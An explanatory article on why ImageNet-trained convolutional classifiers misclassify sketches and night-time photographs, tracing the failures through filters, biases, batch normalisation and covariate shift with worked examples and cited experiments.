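# Why convolutional image classifiers fail on sketches and night scenes, and what the failure says about narrow competence

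## How a convolutional classifier works and what counts as an unfamiliar input

A convolutional neural network is a program that assigns images to classes such as "tabby cat" or "parachute". It uses millions of numerical settings, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts on labelled examples. These networks have dominated image recognition for much of the period since 2012. They are very accurate on ordinary photographs, but much less accurate on drawings of the same objects or photographs of them taken in the dark.

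A person can usually name a dog in a daylight snapshot, a pencil sketch or a photograph from an unlit street. People recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, according to earlier work cited by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, on 200 classes of object. Its error rate was 7.9% for photographs and 63.9% for renditions, which are sketches, paintings, cartoons and other non-photographic depictions. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) found a similar drop for night images in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*. They trained the smaller ResNet-18 on daytime photographs of ten common kinds of object, and it classified 80.4% of new daytime images correctly but only 48.3% of night images.

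Those figures come from earlier networks trained on limited sets of photographs, and models trained on far larger collections from the web have since done better on many tests of this type. The failures are still worth explaining. All three pictures show a dog, so the correct label is the same, but the network receives a different array of numbers for each.

### From pixels to a class

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the strength of red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The grid does not label which pixels belong to an object, such as a dog, and which belong to the lawn behind it.

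The first layer of the network slides small filters over this grid. A filter is a table of weights, often 3 × 3. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it, sums the products and adds a constant b. For a single colour channel x and a filter w, the result at row i and column j is

z(i, j) = b + Σₘ Σₙ w(m, n) · x(i + m, j + n).

This operation is the convolution that gives the networks their name. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that b is zero, and that the filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The result is 0 over an even grey patch, and 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4 where dark fur (0.1) on the left meets bright grass (0.9) on the right. If the two sides are swapped, the result is −2.4. So this filter responds most positively to vertical edges with the dark side on the left. Training sets the weights,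 and a layer usually holds dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own grid of results.

Next comes the rectifier, max(0, z), which leaves positive results alone and replaces negative ones with zero: 2.4 stays and −2.4 vanishes. The step looks trivial, but without something like it a stack of layers would collapse into one large weighted sum, and extra depth would add nothing. (Many networks also rescale the values inside each layer using averages collected in training, a step called batch normalisation.)

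Pooling then shrinks the grid by replacing each small block of values, often 2 × 2, with the block's maximum or average. Part of the purpose is to discard some information about exact position, so that the maximum stays the same when an edge moves by one pixel within a block.

The network repeats these operations many times, and each layer of filters works on the output of the one before. The region of the original image that can affect a given value is that value's receptive field. It is 3 × 3 pixels after one layer of 3 × 3 filters and 5 × 5 after a second, or 8 × 8 if a 2 × 2 pooling step lies between the two. The receptive field keeps growing with depth, so a single value deep in the network can depend on most of the picture. A large receptive field makes it possible to combine an ear, a muzzle and a leg into the outline of a dog, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a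 network that does so.

At the top, a network such as ResNet-50 averages each of its last grids down to a single number. This leaves a list h of 2,048 numbers, and the score for class k is one more weighted sum, zₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼhⱼ. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The probabilities pₖ are all positive and add up to 1. With only three classes, dog, mop and tricycle, scores of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Scores of −10, −13 and −14 become the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Weak evidence for every class can therefore produce a probability close to 1 for one of them. The classifier also has no output for "none of these", so softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes even when the input resembles none of them.

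*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) presents a collection of 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering 1,000 classes. AlexNet, the network that started the surge of interest in convolutional networks in 2012, classified 12.0% of them correctly. It labelled a sketch of an Afghan hound a mop, with probability 0.74, and a sketch of a tricycle a safety pin, with probability 0.51, although the correct class was available both times. A user who accepted only answers with a probability above 0.7 would still have accepted the mop label.

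### What the design fixes in advance

*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes two restrictions that separate a convolutional layer from a general one. Each output value depends only on a local patch of the input, and the layer applies the same filter at every position. If the dog moves from the left of the frame to the right, the pattern of filter responses moves with it and otherwise stays nearly the same, with slight differences caused by image borders and pooling. The later averaging then removes most of the remaining information about position. As Lengyel and colleagues point out, this greatly reduces the amount of training data needed, because the training set needn't show dogs in every part of the frame.

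The design has no similar built-in tolerance for changes in light level or drawing style. Multiplying every pixel by 0.1, a crude imitation of dusk, reduces the edge response in the example above from 2.4 to 0.24, and nothing in the design makes the later layers treat the two numbers alike. Similarly, a filter that responds to fur will respond weakly to a sketch of an animal if the inside of the outline is blank paper. A network can still learn to tolerate such changes, depending on which images are in its training set.

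### What the network is trained on

Most experiments in this field use part of ImageNet as the training set. The full database holds some 14 million images, but the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "a model trained on ImageNet" usually means one trained on the 2012 competition subset. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, and 1,281,167 training photographs. The organisers entered the class names and their synonyms into image search engines, in English and in translation, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object. The labels are good, with only five errors found in a hand check of 1,500 test images.

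The pictures in the training set are less varied than its size suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the instruction to annotators: "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Nobody seems to have excluded night scenes on purpose, but the set contains hardly any. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, counted roughly 255 low-light pictures in the 2012 training set, about one in 5,000.

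Training consists of adjusting the weights, in many small steps, so as to lower the average loss over these examples:

(1/N) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and p the softmax probability that the network gives to that label. A probability of 0.94 on the right class costs 0.06, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Since this is an average, each image has the same weight in it, and the 255 dark ones make up 0.02% of the terms. Sketches contribute next to nothing. A decision rule that works on the photographs and would fail on drawings (a shortcut, in the field's term) incurs almost no penalty for that failure.

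We can treat the training images as a sample from a larger population. The training distribution, P, is that population together with the frequency of each kind of image in it. For ImageNet, P is roughly the images that photographers had put on the web by about 2010 and that search engines returned for a thousand particular names.

### Why a good test score doesn't carry over

Researchers judge a trained network on images held out from training. Russakovsky and colleagues gathered 150,000 more photographs by the same method and split them at random into 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, so these images also come from P, or very nearly. The error rate on such a set is a precise estimate of the error rate over the whole population. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the standard deviation of this estimate as at most √(0.25/n) for n test images, which is 0.22 percentage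 points for 50,000 images.

The precision applies only to P. Let Q be another distribution, say pencil sketches of the same thousand classes. The held-out set contains very few of the images that determine the error rate under Q. Two networks could agree on every photograph in P, and so have identical test scores, while one classified every sketch correctly and the other none. If the correct labels follow the same rule in both populations, a single network's two error rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. That distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no images in common. Between photographs and sketches it is close to 1, so the bound allows the two error rates to differ by almost any amount. Wang and colleagues mention a more general result, that learning on one distribution and succeeding on another is an unsolvable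 problem without some restriction on how the two are related. They add that people, in practice, cope with many such changes.

Even images collected to match P can follow a different distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues report that when another group repeated ImageNet's collection procedure in 2019, networks of many designs lost 11 to 14% in accuracy on the new photographs. A later analysis put the loss at 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the new set was assembled. Sketches are much further from P than these images, which were still colour photographs of the same classes.

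### Two meanings of unfamiliar

The change from photographs to sketches is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the correct label for any given image, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A domain is a set of images that share a style or a recording condition. Photographs, sketches and night scenes are three domains, and covariate shift is often a move from one domain to another.

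Night scenes fit the definition slightly less well. One of the ten lighting types that Loh and Chan distinguish consists of images with hardly any visible detail, and the worst of these may not contain enough information for anyone to identify what they show. An error on such an image reflects lost information. If a person can still make out a dog in a dark image, the classifier's error needs another explanation.

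An object of an unknown class poses a different problem. If a network's list of classes does not include giraffes, every label it can give a photograph of a giraffe is wrong. The best response would be to abstain, which softmax alone cannot express. A sketch of an Afghan hound, by contrast, has a correct label on the list. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates covariate shift from changes in the concepts or labels themselves, which the literature often calls "semantic" shifts. The failures on sketches and night scenes involve known classes in unfamiliar form. They are informative because the network misclassifies the object even though the correct label is available and it has been trained on hundreds of examples.

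Researchers call an input out of distribution when images of its kind are rare or absent in the training distribution. This depends on the training set, so the same sketch can be out of distribution for one network and ordinary for another. Li and colleagues make this point about blurred and noisy images, which were unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet but appear in large numbers in LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of images from the web. They had to invent six highly artificial distortions to get images that were unfamiliar to recent models, and on those the best models matched or beat the best human observers. A high score on an old test may therefore mean either that a model copes with unfamiliar input or that its training data included similar images.

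### Narrow and general competence

As a working definition, narrow competence is success that holds only for the tasks, input conditions or cues a system was trained on. A cue is any property of the image that carries information about the class, such as colour, texture or shape. General competence is success that persists when the tasks, input conditions or available cues change without further training. The definition excludes further training because a network retrained on sketches and then tested on sketches has gained a second narrow competence, and its score is not evidence of general competence.

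General and narrow competence are matters of degree, and both need a stated range. ResNet-50's competence is general across positions of the dog in the frame, largely because its designers built that in. It is much narrower across drawing styles, but the model still classifies 36.1% of renditions correctly, far more than the one in 200 expected from guessing, so something does carry over from the photographs.

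## What a sketch does to the network

A pencil drawing of a dog keeps the animal's outline but leaves out most other details, including the colour, fur, shading and usually the background. A person can recognise the dog from little more than the outline, but a network trained on photographs often can't, for reasons that begin with its first layer of filters.

### Edges and lines

The filter [−1, 0, 1] is a one-row version of the vertical-edge filter described earlier. In a photograph, the boundary of an object is usually a step from one brightness to another. A row of pixels that crosses from a pale wall to a dark coat might be (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2). The filter fits on this row in two positions and gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in both. A pen line has equally white paper on both sides, so its row looks like (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). The filter fits on this row in three positions and gives −1, 0 and +1.

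Since the rectifier turns negative results into zero, a network that is to detect both kinds of edge needs a second filter, the mirror image [1, 0, −1]. After the rectifier, the two filters give these responses:

| Row of pixels | Filter [−1, 0, 1] | Filter [1, 0, −1] |
|---|---|---|
| Edge in a photograph (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Pen line (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

An edge in a photograph typically activates either a filter for bright-to-dark edges or one for dark-to-bright edges. A pen line activates both, two pixels apart, and pooling may then discard even that small distance, so the next layer receives both edges in practically the same place. Whiskers, wires and twigs have this effect in photographs too, but the boundary between a dog and a lawn seldom does. A later filter that responds to the flank of a dark animal on bright grass would get part of its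 usual input from a drawn line, but it would also get the opposite edge signal, which training may have given a negative weight.

How much harm this does depends on the weights. Real first layers also contain wider filters, and some of these have a dark centre and bright sides, so they respond to lines directly. The example shows only that a line drawing differs from a photograph in its contours as well as in its lack of surfaces.

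### Blank surfaces and a forced choice

The difference is greater inside the outline. A row of pixels across fur might have the values (0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2), and the filter gives 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. These responses are weak but cover the animal's whole body, and the middle layers can combine such responses into features for fur, feathers or woven cloth. Blank paper gives 0 at every position. The middle layers therefore lose almost all the surface features, along with the shading that indicates a rounded body, but they still receive the corners, curves and junctions of the contour.

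The gaps between a sketch's lines also lower the averages at the top of the network. For a standard input, ResNet-50's last grids have 7 × 7 cells, and the network averages each grid into one number. If a feature's response is 1 in 30 of the 49 cells and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.61. If only the outline triggers the feature, say in 8 cells, the average drops to 0.16.

The last layer still has to pick a class. A simple classifier might have two classes, dog and envelope, and three features: fur, animal outline, and thin dark marks on white. The score for dog is 6 × fur + 2 × outline, and the score for envelope is 4 × marks. If a photograph of a dog has fur at 1, outline at 0.5 and marks at 0, dog scores 7 and envelope scores 0. In a drawing of the same dog, fur drops to 0, marks rise to 1, and outline stays at 0.5. The outline still adds 1 to the dog score, but the 6 from fur is gone,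 so dog scores 1 and envelope scores 4. Softmax then gives "envelope" a probability of 0.95.

### Silhouettes and outlines

The numbers in that example are invented, but "envelope" was a frequent answer in a real experiment. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, gave 40 outline drawings, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, to AlexNet and to VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. Both networks had been trained on photographs. Neither ranked the correct class first for any drawing. VGG-19 ranked it in its top five for two drawings, and AlexNet for one. "Envelope" was VGG-19's first or second choice for 14 of the 40 drawings, and "corkscrew" for 10.

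Baker and colleagues trace the wrong answer "envelope" to training photographs of white envelopes with black writing on them. Other wrong answers, such as "hook" and "safety pin", are names of thin objects with nothing in the middle, so the network may sometimes have treated the ink itself as the object. People easily named all the outlines, even when the drawings were mixed with photographs.

The networks did better on silhouettes. For 40 black shapes on a white background, VGG-19 had the correct class in its top five 20 times and AlexNet 15 times. When Baker and colleagues tested outlines of the same 40 shapes, the number of correct answers fell to three. This is close to a direct test of the line-and-edge calculation, because the contour is identical and only the step from white to black has become a line.

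However, filling in a shape also gives it a dark surface, like those in photographs of objects against a bright sky, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of edge type. The network classified only seven shapes correctly when they were white on black and nine when they were red on white, although all the filled shapes have step edges. So the type of edge can't be the whole explanation, and the colour of the surface must matter too.

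In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) removed one property after another from the same images. They started with 160 colour images of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They kept only images that four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) all classified correctly, so that any later errors would come from the changes to the images. They then made greyscale versions, black silhouettes, and line images drawn by an edge-detection program.

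Volunteers saw each picture for no more than 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise meant to cut short further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Both people and networks recognised the greyscale pictures about as well as the coloured ones, so the lack of colour alone does not explain the networks' trouble with sketches. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the edge images.

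Geirhos and colleagues point out a confound in these tests. An edge image has almost no texture, but its statistics also differ greatly from those of the training photographs. A network could fail on it because it depends on texture or because it fails on any unfamiliar style. They therefore made images with more natural statistics, in which shape and texture pointed to different classes.

Networks classify drawings far more accurately when the drawings show surfaces. Baker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, in which networks trained on photographs correctly classified 80 to 90% of coloured-in line drawings of common objects. Being drawn by hand is evidently no great obstacle in itself. Accuracy fell as more of the surface was removed, to around 70% without colour and about 40% for plain silhouettes. Colour mattered more here than in Geirhos's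 photographs, perhaps because drawings have less texture for the networks to use.

### Larger collections of sketches

ImageNet-Sketch, on which AlexNet scored 12.0%, extends the test to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" and each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and took 100 pictures per class. They deleted irrelevant and mislabelled pictures by hand to reach 50 per class, adding flipped and rotated copies where too few remained.

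AlexNet had the correct class among its top five for 24.8% of the sketches. Some of its errors resemble those on Baker's outlines. For example, it classified a stethoscope as a hook, an error that Wang and colleagues attribute to the objects' similar curves.

The low scores exaggerate the failure somewhat, because the classes include so many breeds of dog that a person would also get some of these drawings wrong. But the test is lenient in using mostly highly detailed drawings, as Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) observe in *From photos to sketches*. AlexNet is an old network, but ResNet-50's better score on renditions is not comparable, because that test had fewer classes and included coloured pictures.

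In *SketchTransfer* (2019), Lamb, Ozair and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to recognise sketches if it saw many of them without labels. Their photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The sketches came from Quick, Draw!, a Google project in which volunteers had 20 seconds to draw a named thing. Nine classes, including cat, ship and truck, occur in both sources. The test set had 22,500 sketches.

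| Training | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 11% |
| Labelled photographs, plain training | 23.3% |
| Labelled photographs, best variant | 38.7% |
| Labelled photographs and 90,000 unlabelled sketches, best method | 58.9% |
| Labelled sketches | 87.3% |

The best method that used unlabelled sketches combined several techniques. One trains a second network to tell photographs from sketches using the classifier's internal features, while the classifier learns features that make this difficult. Another penalises the classifier if a tiny change to an image alters its prediction. The combination fell 28 points short of training with labels on sketches, although it had almost matched it on the easier problem of moving between photographed house numbers and handwritten digits.

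The last row of the table shows that even a hurried doodle at this resolution usually contains enough information to identify its class. The network trained only on photographs did best on planes, trucks and ships. Cats and dogs were hard to separate even after training with unlabelled sketches. Lamb and colleagues note that many people draw just the face, so the only clear difference is the ears, which are pointed for a cat and round for a dog. Photographs show ears too, but if other cues already separate the two animals, the network may not learn to detect ear shape.

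### A convolutional network trained on sketches

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans*, provide strong evidence that the convolutional design can work for drawings. They used 20,000 freehand sketches in 250 categories, drawn by 1,350 people, repeatedly training on two thirds of them and testing on the rest. Their convolutional network, Sketch-a-Net, classified 74.9% correctly, compared with 73.1% for people in an earlier study. AlexNet, which was designed for photographs, reached 68.6% when they retrained it on the sketches.

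The claim in the title needs some qualification. The full system consists of five networks that work on images with different amounts of blur, and each also receives information about the order in which the person drew the strokes, which a finished drawing does not show. A single network without this information scored 72.2%, roughly level with people.

Part of the network's advantage also came from telling similar categories apart. On four categories of bird (seagull, flying bird, standing bird and pigeon), the network averaged 42.5% accuracy and people 24.8%. People recognised only 2.5% of the seagulls. With more than 50 labelled examples per category, a network can learn what contributors to this collection tended to draw when asked for a seagull.

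Yu and colleagues adapted the design to drawings by giving the first layer filters of 15 × 15 pixels, larger than AlexNet's 11 × 11 and far larger than the 3 × 3 filters then becoming popular. They reasoned that texture can identify a small round patch in a photograph as an eye or a button, but in a sketch the patch is only a circle, so the network needs to take in its surroundings. After training, the filters still resembled Gabor filters, striped patches that researchers usually associate with learning from natural images.

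In the same experiments, Yu and colleagues kept AlexNet's ImageNet weights fixed and used labelled sketches to train only a simple new classifier on its internal features. Accuracy was 67.1%, just 1.5 points lower than for an AlexNet with all its layers retrained on sketches. The features learned from photographs were almost as useful for classifying sketches as features learned from sketches. Much of the failure must therefore arise in the step from those features to a class.

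### How people compare

Adults have had training on drawings. Most of them grew up with picture books, and someone pointed at a drawing of a dog and said "dog". A network that has seen only photographs is at a disadvantage against them in recognizing sketches.

Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, tried to remove this advantage by raising a child with almost no pictures until he was 19 months old. He learned words from toys and other solid objects, and nobody taught him what pictures showed. When they tested him with line drawings and photographs of familiar things, he could name them.

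A child who had seen almost no pictures in his first 19 months could recognise line drawings. His case refutes the claim that nobody can do this without lessons in pictures, but it can't show how common the ability is or that it is inborn. He had still seen some pictures, and he had spent those months handling solid objects and seeing them move, from every side, which is training that ImageNet does not offer. The case makes it hard to attribute human skill with drawings to labelled drawings alone, but it doesn't show what else is responsible.

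Brain recordings also show how quickly adults recognise drawings. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* reports that information about an object's category emerged about as quickly for drawings as for colour photographs. This makes it less likely that people first decipher a drawing by some slower process.

Singer and colleagues compared people and a network on the same pictures. They took photographs of 42 objects, cut out from their backgrounds, and had a professional artist draw each object twice, once as a line drawing that followed the contours closely and once as a looser sketch with less detail and some distorted contours and proportions. In an online experiment, 480 people each saw only photographs, only line drawings or only sketches, and typed a one-word name for each picture. The network was VGG-16, a 16-layer relative of VGG-19.

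| | Photographs | Line drawings | Loose sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16 trained on photographs | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16 after retraining its later layers on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

With 42 pictures of each kind, 14% is six drawings and 2% is one sketch, so differences of a few points mean little. But the contrast in the first two rows is too large for the small sample to matter. People lost one percentage point between photographs and line drawings, while the network lost 65.

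### Where the network loses the drawing

Singer and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the network starts to treat photographs and drawings differently. For a given layer, they recorded the responses to all 42 photographs and calculated how dissimilar the responses were for each of the 861 pairs of objects. They did the same for the drawings and correlated the two sets of dissimilarities. The correlation is high if objects that produce similar responses as photographs also do so as drawings.

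The correlation between photographs and drawings rose from the first of VGG-16's five pooling layers to the fourth, then fell sharply towards the output. The correlation between photographs and loose sketches was lower but followed the same pattern, ending close to zero. The middle layers evidently retain enough of the contour to preserve many of the relations between objects, even if they lose the fur.

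Part of the rise comes from the architecture, since a VGG-16 with random weights showed it too. The random network did not show the later fall. Training on photographs therefore makes the responses to photographs and drawings somewhat more alike in the earlier layers and much less alike in the later ones.

The measure compares only relations within each set of pictures, so it would stay high even if the responses to all the drawings had shifted together, away from the responses to the photographs. A shift like this does appear from the third pooling layer on, where drawings and sketches formed a cluster separate from the photographs.

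To test how the shift affects classification, Singer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate natural from manufactured objects using the network's responses. From the fourth pooling layer on, a classifier trained on responses to drawings worked on other drawings, and it also worked on loose sketches. A classifier trained on responses to photographs did no better than chance on drawings or sketches. The later layers still carry information about what a drawing shows, but in a form that a classifier fitted to photographs cannot use.

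The retrained network in the last row of the table supports this account. Singer and colleagues froze the weights up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained everything after it on about 51,000 images from ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on line drawings rose from 14% to 79%, and accuracy on photographs did not change significantly. This agrees with the 67.1% that Yu and colleagues obtained using features AlexNet had learned from photographs, although the network and the drawings were different. Both methods required labelled drawings, so neither result is evidence that the original network was generally competent, but they do show that it already had most of what it needed to classify drawings.

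Even after retraining, the network classified only 21% of the loose sketches correctly. Singer and colleagues suggest that the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch may be too detailed to prepare a network for such sparse ones, or that very abstract sketches may require a way of relating parts across the whole object that standard convolutional networks lack. Sketch-a-Net's results favour the first explanation, since it could handle thousands of crude amateur sketches after training on similar ones. But it had dozens of labelled examples in every category, so it may have learned how people usually draw the parts without relating them to one another.

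## What darkness does to the network

Unlike a sketch, a dark photograph may keep an object's surface as well as its outline, but with lower pixel values. In the simplest case, darkening multiplies every pixel value by the same fraction, so the picture loses no information except through rounding. One could build a network that always classifies the dark picture and the bright original identically. The networks in common use may classify them differently, because they contain constants that training has fitted to daylight.

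### Dimming and nothing else

Suppose a network consists only of convolutions, rectifiers, pooling layers and a last weighted sum, and that all the added constants b, known as biases, are zero. Now multiply every pixel by a positive number a. A convolution without a bias is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its results change by the factor a. The rectifier passes this factor on, because max(0, az) = a · max(0, z) when a is positive. So does pooling, since the maximum or average of a block of values shrinks in the same proportion as the values. The same argument applies at each layer in turn, so the class scores f(x) satisfy

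f(ax) = a f(x) for every a > 0.

If dog has the highest score in the bright picture, it also has the highest score in the dim one, but its probability is lower. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 for dog, mop and tricycle gave dog a probability of 0.936. At a quarter of the light, the scores are 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the probability of dog drops to 0.54.

Because of biases, dimming an image changes the mixture of features as well as their strength. Suppose a filter gives 0.8 at the edge of a dog's ear and the bias is −0.5. The sum is 0.3, and the rectifier lets it through. At a quarter of the light, the filter gives 0.2, the sum is −0.3, and the rectifier outputs zero. This feature disappears from the later layers once the light falls below 62.5% of its original level, while a feature with a bias of zero only gets weaker.

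A positive bias has the opposite effect, because it adds a constant that doesn't shrink as the image darkens. Suppose a feature has strength h, and the network scores dog as 2h and mop as 0.5h + 0.9. Dog wins by 2 to 1.4 when h is 1, but if dimming cuts h to 0.25, mop wins by 1.025 to 0.5. In complete darkness every image is the same grid of zeros, so the network gives them all the same class, which depends only on its constants.

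Many programs introduce another constant before the first layer by subtracting the average brightness of the training photographs from every pixel. If that average is 0.45, white fur at 0.9 becomes 0.45 and a black nose at 0.1 becomes −0.35. At a quarter of the light, the fur becomes −0.225 and the nose becomes −0.425, so both values are negative.

### Averages stored in daylight

Batch normalisation introduces constants of the same kind at many layers. It works on one channel at a time, a channel being the grid of results from a single filter. During training, the network computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the channel over the current batch of images, and replaces each value z with

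γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are numbers that it learns. After training it may have to classify a single image, so it normally uses values of μ and σ that it stored during training.

A channel might have a stored mean of 10 and a stored standard deviation of 4, with γ at 1 and β at 0. Its normalized daytime values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rectifier passes roughly half of them. If night images give this channel a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the normalized values have a mean of (3 − 10)/4 = −1.75 and a standard deviation of 1/4 = 0.25. A value would have to lie seven standard deviations above the night-time mean to pass the rectifier, so the channel's output is practically always zero. If β were 2, most night-time values would pass, but they would vary only a quarter as much as daytime values.

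The obvious remedy, which needs no labels, is to recompute μ and σ from night images. The output in the example then returns to a mean of 0 and a deviation of 1. The correction is exact if the whole batch is uniformly dimmer and no other constants affect the calculation, because μ and σ shrink by the same factor as z. However, a batch of only dogs would give a fur channel a high mean, and subtracting that mean would remove much of the evidence for dogs. Lengyel and colleagues note that the method relies on large batches in which the classes are evenly represented.

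In *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested how a network performs under new lighting when it keeps its stored values. They trained small convolutional networks on photographs of objects in five categories, all taken under one lighting arrangement, then tested them under that arrangement and five others. A plain network classified 88.4% of images correctly in the familiar light and 46.4% in the worst of the others, while a network with batch normalisation managed 89.2% and 37.4%. The batch-normalised network's results in the worst light varied a lot between training runs, and it did slightly better than the plain one under two of the other arrangements. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that stored averages cause the drop in accuracy, but batch normalisation evidently gave no dependable protection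 against it.

### What else changes after sunset

Real night photographs are noisier than daytime ones, as well as dimmer. Light arrives as separate photons, and a pixel that should catch N of them will typically be off by about √N. By day a pixel might catch 10,000 photons with a random error of 100, or 1%. With a hundredth of the light it catches 100, and the error is 10, or 10%. A camera can brighten the picture afterwards, but this multiplies the error along with the signal. On a patch of fur with values around 0.4, a 10% error is 0.04 per pixel, and a filter that subtracts one pixel from another has an error of about 0.06. The fur in the earlier example produced responses of only 0.1 to 0.2, so its texture would be hard to distinguish from noise, while a strong outline would be much easier to detect.

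Lamplight is also coloured. An orange street lamp might reduce red to 0.5 of its daytime value, green to 0.3 and blue to 0.05, so the rule f(ax) = a f(x), which requires a single factor for all three, no longer applies. For a grey coat with all three colours at 0.6, a filter that subtracts blue from red gives 0 in daylight but 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 under the lamp, and the later layers receive evidence of an orange coat.

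Bright lamps in the frame cause glare and can push pixels to their maximum value, which erases all detail there. The lawn or street behind the object may go black, so the network loses any help it got from the background. The camera may also compensate for the dark by keeping the shutter open longer, which blurs moving things, or by smoothing away noise, which removes some texture too.

Darkness can also reverse the contrast at an edge. An office window is usually darker than the wall around it by day and brighter at night, so its frame activates filters for the opposite type of edge. Babaiee and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by training networks on black handwritten digits on white and then inverting the test images. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 29.0%. Adding two fixed filters modelled on retinal cells, one for a bright centre with a darker surround and the other for the reverse,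 raised accuracy on the inverted digits to 93.9%. In the worst lighting of the earlier experiment, the same filters raised accuracy only from 46.4% to 56.7%, which suggests that reversed edges cause a small part of the errors there.

Papers disagree about whether contrast is low or high at night, because they study different scenes and use the word differently. *Day2Dark* (Zhang, Doughty and Snoek, 2022) attributes errors on dark videos partly to low colour contrast. Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, found substantially higher contrast in night-time street scenes than in daytime ones, and mention bright street lights and neon signs. They define contrast as √2 times the standard deviation of the brightness divided by its mean. By this definition, a daytime scene with a mean of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.2 has a contrast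 of 0.57, while a night scene with a mean of 0.1 and a deviation of 0.08 has a contrast of 1.13, even though its pixels differ less in absolute terms. A network with fixed biases is sensitive to these absolute differences.

### Tests of light alone and of real nights

To measure the effect of lighting by itself, Lengyel and colleagues generated images with a program that simulates the physics of reflection. From three-dimensional models of objects in ten classes, they rendered 1,000 training images per class under a lamp of normal strength and neutral colour. The test images showed objects from the same classes under weaker, stronger, redder and bluer lamps. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 dropped quickly as the lighting moved away from the training condition. The camera and location stayed the same, so a change of light is enough to cause errors.

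They then compared the network's internal values for normal and dark test images. The distribution of average channel responses had shifted at every depth they examined, from early layers to late ones. One would expect this if a change at the input passes through a series of fixed constants, though the measurement doesn't separate the effect of biases from that of stored averages.

The ResNet-18 that lost 32 points between day and night had the harder task of classifying real photographs. They came from CODaN (Common Objects Day and Night), which Lengyel and colleagues assembled from ImageNet, the everyday scenes in COCO, and Loh and Chan's Exclusively Dark. CODaN has ten classes, each with 1,000 daytime training images, 300 daytime test images and 300 nighttime test images.

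The 32-point gap may not be entirely due to light. Exclusively Dark contains only low-light pictures, so the night test set must draw on the three sources in different proportions from the day set, and its objects may be smaller, more crowded or more often half hidden. The published results also do not report how well people, or a network trained on similar images, score on the night images, and either score would help to show how hard those images are. The rendered images, by contrast, isolate the effect of light but lack the noise and clutter of a real street.

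In *Enabling Image Recognition on Constrained Devices Using Neural Network Pruning and a CycleGAN*, Lidfeldt, Isaksson and colleagues (2020) report a small experiment that used the same fixed camera by day and night in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden. They trained a compact convolutional network on daytime frames to choose between pedestrian, dog walker, cyclist and empty. The network correctly classified all 180 daytime test images of the empty underpass but none of the 106 night-time ones, 97% of which it labelled "pedestrian".

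The network's accuracy on actual pedestrians fell only from 90% to 80%, while its accuracy on cyclists fell from 60% to 35%. The smaller drop for pedestrians is weak evidence of robustness, because a network that reports a pedestrian in an empty tunnel will also be right whenever there is one. The frames came from short clips at one per second, so the daytime test images probably closely resembled the training images, and the daytime scores may be too high. Still, the network went from classifying every empty scene correctly to classifying none correctly, which is hard to explain without the change in illumination.

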